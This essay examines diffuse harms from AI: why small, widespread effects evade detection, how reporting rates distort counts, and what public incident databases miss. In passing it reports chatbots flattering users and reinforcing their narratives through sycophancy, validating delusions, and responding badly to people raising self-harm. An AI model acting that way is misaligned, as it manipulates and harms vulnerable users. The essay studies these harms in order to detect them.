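# Diffuse Harms from AI: Detecting Them Early Enough to Respond

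## What diffuse harm from AI is

Diffuse harm from AI is small or ambiguous in each case but large in total, because it falls on many people or comes from many uses or decisions. A car crash is the opposite kind of harm. On 23 January 2026, during school drop-off hours, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the same day and filed a formal report five days later. NHTSA's file lists one incident and one injury (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, got up at once and walked to the sidewalk with minor injuries (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). By early March, a second federal agency had published a preliminary sequence of events, including the car's model (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Federal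 safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*).

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. The example is an illustration, not a claim that every system behaves this way. Each answer is sympathetic, gives a plausible reading of the quarrel and breaks no rule. But across many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same story, learns which explanations the person accepts, and makes other explanations harder to consider. Suppose this leaves thousands of people slightly worse off. The harm doesn't occur at a single moment or place, and the people affected may not think that anything has happened to them, so nobody files a report and no agency opens an investigation.

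The phrase has also been used more broadly. In a law review article about rare and extreme AI risks, Kolt argued that companies building AI do not bear the costs of "diffuse societal harms" and so have little incentive to install safeguards. Kolt was referring to sudden catastrophes as well as slow damage. The argument applies at least as well to the narrower sense, in which no single case is large, because a company is unlikely to pay for harm that nobody can trace back to it.

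### How small effects add up

The simplest form is many similar incidents, each minor, that add up. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten cases through a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention. One case was the chatbot Grok, whose users made non-consensual sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. On a five-level severity scale a single image might score 2 or 3, while the whole mass of them reaches 4 or 5. ("Small" is a word about the scale here. For the person in the picture it may be nothing of the kind.)

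Effects can also build up inside one person, as in the example of the quarrel. *Sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is the standard mechanism. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes how someone who talks at length with a sycophantic system can end up with a distorted picture of themselves, because they receive repeated approval without the friction that other people normally supply. The user is then badly placed to notice, because the distortion affects the judgment they would need to detect it. Adding up bad answers would miss much of this harm, since the same exchanges in a different order might do none. Li and colleagues point out that repeating an answer can make it more credible, that a request for information becomes more persuasive once there is trust, and that details a user shared for separate tasks reveal more when someone combines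 them.

Diffuse harm can also be a change in an institution or a market that no single use of AI causes. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, gives the example of officials who receive an AI system's suggestion about a welfare claim or a possible tax fraud. The official formally makes the decision, but has a backlog, may lack the knowledge to judge the suggestion, and comes to treat a proper review as a source of delay. Even if each decision is correct, thousands of them together change who really decides and who can answer for the outcome. *Collective Societal Risks*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, makes the similar point that EU rules on commerce concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and leave out the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Arguments about gradual disempowerment concern the extreme case, in which people slowly lose control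 of their own institutions.

These differences affect how each harm can be detected. Anyone with good enough records can count similar incidents. To see a build-up, a researcher has to follow the same person over time, ideally alongside comparable people who don't use the system. A change in an institution has no individual cases to count, and is visible, if at all, in the institution's overall performance.

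### Individual, collective and societal harm

Harms also differ in whose interests they damage. Smuha, the usual reference on this question, treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including a non-physical one such as a right. If a facial recognition system works worse on people of colour and this leads to discrimination against a particular person, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of such harms across the affected group, whose members may be strangers to one another. *Societal harm* is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, including people the system has never scanned. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

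Even a complete record of complaints would not reveal societal harm, because people with no direct contact with a system have no ordinary grounds to complain. This is true even if, as a sceptic could argue, societal harm is only a sum of harms to individuals, who each have an interest in living among equals. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and typically comes from a widespread or repeated practice. Even people who are directly affected often stay silent. They may not know that an opaque system has harmed them, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem, or they may find the harm too slight to be worth challenging, which is the threshold problem.

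The idea that harm can be serious without being a single event is older than the debate about AI. Nixon (2013) coined the term "slow violence" in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, first published in 2011, for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, scattered over time and space. People ordinarily think of violence as immediate and explosive, and typically do not regard this kind of destruction as violence at all. Nixon's examples include the pesticide DDT and the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested dozens of nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s and the damage to newborn children continued well into the 1980s. Nixon argues that such casualties mostly go uncounted, partly because there is no single dramatic scene to film.

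In *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, Teo (2025) applies the idea to AI and argues that people are becoming less able to understand harms from AI systems or hold anyone accountable for them, which undermines the purpose of human rights. The analogy captures how hard these harms are to see, but it is weaker on evidence. Fallout and pesticides leave residues that a laboratory can find decades later, while a shift in someone's judgement leaves no comparable trace, and any record of it will often be in a company's logs.

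### Incidents, hazards and standing conditions

Most of the existing machinery for recording harm from AI works with the notion of an *AI incident*. The most influential definition is that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, set out by Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. This definition counts a single event, a series of events or a "circumstance" as an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction has caused, even indirectly, at least one of four kinds of harm:

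- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is the same thing one step earlier, something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards.

Other incident collections use different definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes alleged harms and near harms, whereas another repository, AIAAIC, requires a "sudden" event, according to a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Legal definitions are mostly narrower. The broad definitions all describe a bounded event, or a series of them, in which an AI system allegedly did harm or nearly did.

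Much diffuse harm is what Gomez and colleagues call a *standing condition*, meaning harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to pick out. Their examples are psychological harm from talking to chatbots, cumulative manipulation, and the slow decay of reliable information. They distinguish a standing condition from a hazard, which may never hurt anyone, because a standing condition is already hurting people.

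In principle, the OECD definition covers much diffuse harm. It includes the word "circumstance", and Perset and Aranda state that psychological harm counts as harm to health, that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and that harm can be prolonged. But diffuse harm is hard to record in a register, because it is unclear whether a model that does a little harm to each of a million people has caused one incident or a million. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

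### When a change is a harm

People who use AI a lot will change, and so will the institutions they work in, but change alone is not evidence of harm. Advice is meant to change what people believe or do, and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. Li and colleagues mention studies in which users of AI companions reported momentary reductions in loneliness over the course of a week. They say that anyone who claims harm must name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use, with both the standard and the evidence open to challenge. By this rule, a finding that people rely on chatbots more would not show harm, but a finding that people who rely on them more become worse at making decisions without them would.

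Even a crash has to be judged against a standard. Waymo said that its car had performed exactly as planned, according to Axios. That claim is about the car's conduct, and it can be true even though the child's injury is a harm. Diffuse cases often involve no such injury, so whether they count as harm depends mostly on the standard chosen.

AI use also prevents harm. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice to some people may give decent advice to others who would otherwise have had none. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, hold that a full analysis has to consider net harm, after subtracting the harm from other causes that the AI displaced. This is right, but a net figure close to zero can mean either that little is happening or that large benefits to some people offset serious damage to others. Research on adolescents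 and social media, which Li and colleagues cite, found that the link between use and momentary well-being was positive for some teenagers, negative for others and slight or absent for the rest, differences that an average would have hidden. Searching through subgroups until one of them looks bad does not solve this problem, because a careless search will produce false findings.

### Exposure, rates, reports and signals

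To count diffuse harm at all, one needs a few terms from epidemiology. *Exposure* is the number of people, uses or decisions in which a given harm could occur. The *harm rate* is the number of harms divided by the exposure. *Reporting propensity* is the chance that a harm which has occurred gets as far as somebody noticing and recording it. The number of reports that arrive is the product of the three:

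reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Mengesha and colleagues stress that a raw count of incidents mixes these factors together. Such a count can be badly misleading, as invented figures for a chatbot over two years show.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Reporting propensity | 1% | 4% |
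| Reports | 10 | 60 |

Reports have gone up sixfold, but total harm has gone up only by half, and each conversation is half as risky. Most of the increase in reports comes from people reporting more, perhaps after a story in the news. If the share of harmed people who report had instead fallen to half a percent, there would have been seven or eight reports, fewer than in year one, even though 500 more people were harmed.

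A *signal* is a pattern in the data strong enough to justify an investigation, but which does not yet prove a cause. If only exposure had changed, there would have been 30 reports in year two. There were 60, which is a signal. In this case, an investigation would find that reporting had increased and the product had become safer.

Real figures can show the same pattern. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users came to them for support. Exposure, the number of such conversations, rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their rate fell from roughly 60 percent to 33 percent. These rough estimates count responses rather than injuries, and they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to all other chatbots. The method gave only a 59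 percent weight to the conclusion that exposure was growing while the rate fell.

The choice of denominator also needs scrutiny. An OECD presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), found that reported AI incidents are rising in number but holding steady as a proportion of all the AI-related events that the OECD's system detects. The steady proportion is reassuring about the mix of events in the system, but it is little evidence of the risk per use, which can't be estimated without knowing how much people use AI.

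### The chain from exposure to response

Several things have to happen before anyone responds to a diffuse harm. People are exposed to a system when they use it, and some of them are harmed. Someone, perhaps the user, a relative, a doctor or an analyst at the company, has to observe the harm and report it to a body that keeps records. Someone then has to aggregate the reports and decide which of them describe the same thing. The total is a signal only if it stands out from what one would expect. People outside the data team then have to recognise the pattern as real, and a company, regulator or legislature has to respond.

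Losses along the chain multiply. The 1 percent reporting propensity in the table could mean that people notice one harm in ten and report one in ten of those. In that case, a hotline would help people report the harms they notice, but it would not help with the 90 percent that nobody noticed. The *detection lag* is the time between a harm becoming common enough to matter and people recognising it as a pattern.

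In Santa Monica the first four steps took less than a day, and the regulator didn't need to aggregate reports or find a statistical signal, because one case was reason enough to investigate. Diffuse harm can occasionally skip steps too, when a lawsuit or newspaper story brings a single report to public recognition before anyone has counted cases. By the time counting begins, the publicity has already made people more likely to report the harm, and there may be no earlier baseline for comparison.

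## Why a large total harm can go unnoticed

Most diffuse harms never lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper story, so someone has to notice a pattern. Seven obstacles make this difficult, and one harm can easily face several at once.

### Each observer sees too few cases

Suppose an AI system harms 1 in 10,000 of its users each year. Among a billion users, that comes to 100,000 people a year. But a doctor with 750 patients who use the system should expect to see about one case every 13 years.

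Looking after all the users would take about 1.3 million such doctors. In any one year, about 3,600 of them would see two or more cases by chance, and about 90 would see three or more. *Safety and Tolerability of Mass Diethylcarbamazine and Albendazole Administration*, a Kenyan study of treatment for a parasitic disease, used the rule that at least three events are needed to alert anyone to a signal. By that rule, about 90 doctors would have grounds for suspicion, and colleagues could reasonably tell each of them that it was a coincidence.

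The rate in this example is close to one guess about a real harm. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports a survey that asked 4,156 readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of "AI psychosis", a popular name for losing touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. Of these readers, 98.1 percent said no, and the others reported 77 cases. If each reader has about 150 friends, relatives and colleagues, that is 1 case per 8,000 people, which the post rounds to 1 in 10,000 a year. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the blog's readers are unusual and the survey misses anyone whose friends noticed nothing. For people with no known risk factors who became fully psychotic, the post's figure is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the doctor would wait 133 years to see a case. The survey could produce an estimate only because it pooled thousands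 of observers, nearly all of whom had seen no cases.

Even specialists mostly report no cases. Early in 2026 the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms a chatbot had influenced. Of the 93 who answered, 62 had not encountered such a person, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026). (The write-up also describes the question as being about patients who use AI for mental health at all, so some of the other 31 may have met nothing worse than that.)

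If a doctor has seen no cases of a harm in *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people in a row escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 750 patients over one year, the limit is 3/750, or 1 in 250. That is forty times the example's rate of 1 in 10,000, and would mean 4 million people harmed among a billion users. To rule out the example's rate, the doctor would need 40 years without a case. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* puts the number of patients needed at 30,000 to 50,000, depending on how confident one wants to be.

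The rule also assumes that the observer would recognise every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone faced with a count of zero to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. A doctor who would recognise only one case in ten has in effect watched 75 patients, and can't rule out a rate of 1 in 25.

### Small increases disappear into a background rate

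Pooling alone does not solve the doctor's problem, because people were lonely, depressed and badly advised long before chatbots. Researchers have to look for an increase in something that was already common. A distinctive harm would be easier to detect. If chatbots gave 1 user in 1,000 a rash that nobody had seen before, a group of 3,000 users would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

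Suppose that 1.0 percent of people suffer some bad outcome each year anyway, and that AI use raises this to 1.1 percent. Among a billion users, this means a million extra people. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups, here users and non-users:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

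The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no real difference. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives the study 80 percent *power*, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The required sample is about 163,000 people per group. In groups that large, the expected counts are 1,630 cases among non-users and 1,793 among users, a gap of 163. Chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 58 cases, so in much smaller groups chance could easily hide it.

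The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Extra cases per billion users | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 1 million | 163,000 |
| 1.0% | 1.05% | 500,000 | 637,000 |
| 1.0% | 1.01% | 100,000 | 15.6 million |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1 million | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 11% | 10 million | 14,800 |

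The third row is the harm from the doctor example, now added to a background rate of 1 percent.

Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, note that a higher background rate can give a study more power. The first and last rows, which both have an increase of a tenth, show that this is true when the harm multiplies the background rate. When the harm adds a fixed number of cases, a higher background rate makes it harder to find. In simulations in *Generalised weibull model-based approaches to detect non-constant hazard*, one test caught 78 percent of small clusters of early drug reactions (50 cases or fewer) when the background rate was 1 percent, but only 37 percent when it was 5 percent.

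### The cause is ambiguous

These sample sizes assume that users and non-users are alike in every other way, which is rarely true outside a randomised trial. Hammad and colleagues point out that unmeasured differences are an especially plausible explanation for a small effect. If users were already slightly lonelier than non-users, that alone could produce a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, and a larger study would only measure the misleading gap more precisely.

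Li and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or both. Drug researchers call a version of this problem *confounding by indication*. Doctors give antidepressants to people with severe depression, so suicidal thoughts caused by the depression can look like an effect of the pills. Similarly, lonely people have more reason to seek out a chatbot that offers company.

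*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. This is a plausible route to harm, but the same link could appear if people whose social lives are already shrinking use companions more. Fang and colleagues ran into this problem in a four-week experiment. According to Li and colleagues, the type of chatbot interaction that participants were assigned made no significant difference to their outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, the experiment can't show which came first.

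It is also hard to tell from individual cases whether a chatbot caused harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of mental harm linked to chatbots. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of them, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Earlier mental illness appeared in 32.4 percent of all the reports, and earlier psychosis in 5.9 percent. Earlier illness may explain some of the harm, but it may also have made people more vulnerable to harm from a chatbot. Case reports can't settle this because they don't show how each person would have fared without the chatbot.

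A large number of cases does not by itself show that AI is causing harm. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its 800 million weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this figure does not distinguish psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI. Many of these people may have been ill already and just happened to talk to a chatbot, so the total is compatible with AI causing a great deal of harm or very little.

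### Averages conceal the people harmed

Suppose 900 users of a companion app improve by one point on a loneliness scale and 100 get worse by nine points. The average change is zero. A researcher who reported only the average would correctly say that the app had no overall effect, but would miss the 100 people who became lonelier.

Real trials leave room for this. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. However, users who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people.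 Larger effects need not be bad ones, so this is evidence of different responses rather than of hidden damage. (The word games also proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, which should worry anyone who takes it for granted that AI companions are addictive.)

The trial was also small. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages has 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is a fairly large effect. If one user in ten suffered a harm of a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that with the same power would take roughly 1,570 people per group.

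Researchers can look at subgroups, and earlier studies suggest where to start. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites studies in which the effects of AI companions varied with age, attachment style and pattern of use, and notes that heavy, emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly in people who lack support from others. But each subgroup is smaller than the whole sample, which lowers statistical power again. Testing more subgroups also quickly raises the risk of a false finding. With twenty independent subgroups and no real effect in any, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. A subgroup finding is therefore usually convincing only if the researchers predicted it before they looked at the data.

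### Victims may not know, may not say, or may have nobody to tell

Employers usually don't tell rejected job applicants how they reached the decision. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2025), a law review article, describes how software could infer a person's mental health from social media posts and pass the result to a system that screens job applicants. The applicant would never learn of the prediction. Lu also describes a widely used health-scoring system that placed Black patients in a lower risk group than their condition warranted. No patient could have discovered this from their own score, because the error shows up only when somebody compares scores and illness across many patients.

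People who know they were talking to a chatbot may still not see the harm. Of the 185 reports, 40.5 percent described a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that something was wrong. Shame probably also keeps some people from reporting harm. Among the cases with delusions, the most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious, and someone who has recovered from such a belief has good reason to keep quiet about it.

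People who want to report a diffuse harm may find no suitable way to do it. A form for flagging a single answer works for a dangerous instruction, but not for months of reassurance in which every answer was acceptable. Li and colleagues want users to be able to report a whole sequence without picking out one bad sentence. Other routes are also narrow, because legal duties to report generally apply only to serious harm, and public incident databases rely on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases.

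### Nobody who could look bears the cost

Kolt explains the economics with the example of AI tools that write code. If a programmer uses such a tool and a security flaw ends up in a product, the people who later use the product suffer most, although they never touched the tool and have little recourse against the tool's maker. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions, where the polluter does not pay for the damage. If each person loses only a little, suing alone is not worthwhile, and suing together requires them to find one another and agree on the cause.

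The same incentives discourage looking for harm. An AI company often has the best records, but it would have to pay for the study and face embarrassment or lawsuits if the result was bad, while most of the benefit would go to users. A doctor or a school has some reason to care but can't see the records. We should therefore expect too little investigation, but still some. OpenAI, for example, published its estimates of users in distress, and a company may want to find a problem before a journalist does.

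### Attention and law favour concrete events

Even people whose job is to look for harm may overlook diffuse harms. Li and colleagues trace this to salience, attribution and measurement. A catastrophe is easy to picture, and a dangerous answer can be copied, inspected and given to a team to fix, but a slow change in someone's confidence leaves no such record. The change is also hard to attribute to AI, and measuring it requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a time period.

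Li and colleagues argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They call this *trajectory neglect*. Testers make this mistake when they conclude that a system is safe for long-term use because they found no unacceptable response in a sample of its outputs. Testing longer conversations does not fix this if the testers grade only the final answer. Li and colleagues are right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how much harm safety testers have missed.

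Lu argues in *How the Law Can Tame Artificial Intelligence* that harms from algorithms are widespread, intangible and cumulative, while courts and regulators are used to physical injury and financial loss. American courts, for instance, have been reluctant to recognise intangible future harms to privacy. Regulators with limited resources may pursue only the few cases that attract the most public attention. Lu adds that trade secrecy makes it hard for victims to trace a harm to a system.

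The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, does count minor harms spread over many consumers as a substantial injury, as Lu acknowledges in a footnote. The main difficulty in such cases is finding and proving the harm. Lu, for example, lists widespread mental health problems among teenagers as a consequence of algorithmic harms, but later concedes that establishing a causal link has been challenging.

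### Perhaps an unseen harm is absent

All seven obstacles explain why people might fail to see a real harm, but someone could just as easily cite them to explain why nobody sees a harm that does not exist. Li and colleagues are right that difficulty detecting a risk is not evidence that the risk is absent, but it is not evidence that the risk is present either.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubt that AI psychosis is a new kind of illness and suggest that if chatbots could induce psychosis from scratch, one might expect higher rates of clinical incidents. The strength of this objection depends on how often chatbots cause psychosis. Suppose a city of a million people has 270 new cases of psychosis in a typical year, with chance variation of about 16 either way. If everyone there used chatbots and they caused psychosis in 1 person in 100,000, there would be ten extra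 cases, which nobody would notice. At 1 in 10,000, there would be a hundred, which the city's psychiatrists probably would notice. The absence of a surge would therefore be good evidence against the higher rate but almost no evidence against the lower one. It would not refute the blog's estimate of 1 in 10,000, which mostly covers people who were already ill, already at risk or merely became eccentric. In a country of 60 million, even the lower rate would add 600 cases to about 16,200, where chance variation is only about 127, so complete national records could show whether such an increase had occurred if doctors diagnosed and recorded psychosis in the same way throughout.

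A lack of reports is evidence against a harm to the extent that the harm would have produced reports. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 percent of residents say that they have had no burglary with one where only 10 percent have answered. The first is much better evidence that burglary is rare. In the doctor example, which assumes 100,000 cases a year, about 1,000 reports would be expected if 1 percent of victims reported, so getting none would all but refute the claim that there are that many cases. If only 1 in 100,000 reported, one report would be expected, and there would be a 37 percent chance of getting none. By the rule of three, a lack of reports becomes strong evidence once at least three would have been expected.

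Estimating the total harm from the cases a method finds requires an independent estimate of how many cases it would catch. Astral Codex Ten tried to check this in a survey about delusions among people close to its readers, by also asking how many of those people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers gave rates of 0.3 percent for twins and 1.2 percent for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4 and 1.3 percent. This is a good test of whether readers can count the people close to them, but it doesn't show how many delusions they would miss, because a delusion is much easier to hide than a twin or a first name.

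A claim of diffuse harm should therefore specify an outcome, a group of people, a period and a size, because no study can rule out every possible effect. If a study with 163,000 people per group found the same 1 percent rate in both, it still could not rule out an increase of up to about 0.07 percentage points, or nearly 700,000 people among a billion users. Claims of larger effects are easier to refute. For example, someone might claim that using a companion app for a year raises the share of severely lonely users from 20 to 22 percent. A randomised trial with about 6,500 people per group would have 80 percent power to detect this increase. If the trial's confidence interval lay entirely below two percentage points, the claim would be wrong for users like those in the trial. The claim's defenders could reply that the harm falls on a subgroup, but they would have to name the subgroup and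 predict the size of the effect before the next trial.

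## What public incident databases record and miss

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and editors to collect reports of harm from AI, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect cases from the news. When *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them in the autumn of 2026, the first held more than 1,600 incidents and the second more than 17,000 entries. Both depend mainly on journalism, so they usually miss harms that journalists don't report.

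### How a case gets in

A case enters the AI Incident Database when somebody submits a source about it, usually a news article. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or search systematically.

An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to answer: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped to cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't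 rule on whether an allegation is true.

These are sensible rules for a catalogue of events, but they exclude much diffuse harm by design. If a source shows only a statistical disparity or an aggregate risk, editors file it as an "issue" until someone can identify the underlying incidents. For example, a study showing that lending software in general treats women slightly worse would be an issue, whereas one bank's documented refusals could be an incident. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors that even thousands of complaints about an outage do not make it an incident unless it did consequential damage.

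In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added a case involving an Australian patient. According to the entry, an AI tool that transcribes medical appointments had added a false statement to her record that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and she told a national broadcaster about it. The entry shows that such errors happen, but it is almost no help in estimating how many other patients have errors in their notes, especially errors that aren't newsworthy.

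The OECD monitor uses a news service and language models instead of volunteers. The news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and the models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. In one entry, the system filed a general warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks as a hazard because the article described no actual attack. In another, it counted a service outage as an AI incident even though the company denied that AI had caused it. An editor applying Atherton and McGregor's causal question might well have rejected the outage entry.

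A third collection, AIAAIC, uses a definition that requires a "sudden" event, and that word alone would exclude most ongoing conditions. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the three collections' conflicting definitions make it hard to compare research based on them.

### What the totals count

These totals don't measure how many people were harmed, or even how many separate events occurred. The AI Incident Database groups all reports of the same event under one number. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the example of incident 3, which combined 18 reports about the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that editors also group similar later events as "variants" of the first one, including the thousands of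 unreported cases that a single type of model might produce. This keeps the catalogue manageable, but a harm could become a thousand times more common without increasing the incident total.

The OECD monitor, by contrast, tends to overcount. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces months later, such as when a family sues, can become a new entry. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

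General stories can also distort the AI Incident Database. The same search there found 12 matches for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composites. One composite drew on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry described. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two composites.

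Dates cause trouble too. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 incidents that editors added from February to April 2026, and points out that not all of them happened in those months. In September editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife, and whose arrest a local television station had reported in 2022. (Some of this mess is probably incurable. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable.)

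A harm must pass several filters to enter a database, and its chances of passing each one multiply, as they do along the whole chain from exposure to response. Mengesha and colleagues count six filters, from detecting the harm to fitting the database's definition. If one kind of harm had a 90 percent chance of passing each filter and another had a 30 percent chance, about 53 percent of the first kind would get in but only 0.07 percent of the second. The database would over-represent the first kind relative to the second by a factor of more than 700. Their example of a harm that would probably be left out is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has named the pattern.

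Better scoring of recorded incidents can't recover the incidents that were never recorded. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to rate every case in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Its makers added psychological harm and epistemic harm, which are often diffuse, to an older list of ten. But the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the scale rates individual incidents and therefore "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", and gives worker displacement as an example.

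### A test against mandatory crash reports

For most AI harms, no fuller record exists to check news-based data against. Driverless cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their total mileage each year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database.

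They wanted to know whether incident data could show what stage a harm had reached, much as health agencies declare the phase of an epidemic when they can't count every infection. They define six phases:

1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps only because nobody could detect one.
2. *Rare occurrence*: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
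3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls are not yet in place.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: incidents settle at a persistently high rate and become routine.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. *Rare and mitigated*: incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work.

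A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. Most standing conditions would belong in the fourth or fifth phase. A catalogue built on newsworthy events is likely to cover those phases least well, because the harm in them is routine.

The database held 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from 565 reports. It had none in 57 percent of those months. From 2019, where the two records overlap, the database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

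Abraham and colleagues then assigned each month a phase, using the level of incidents and the recent trend. They did this separately for the two records, which gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

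Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers also looked for dates when the level of incidents shifted. They found five in the state's record and three in the database, and only two coincided.

Slow reporting is part of the problem. The mean delay between an event and its report was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so many reports appeared quickly and a few appeared very late. Delay doesn't explain the mismatch, though. When the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the highest correlation was only 0.199, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

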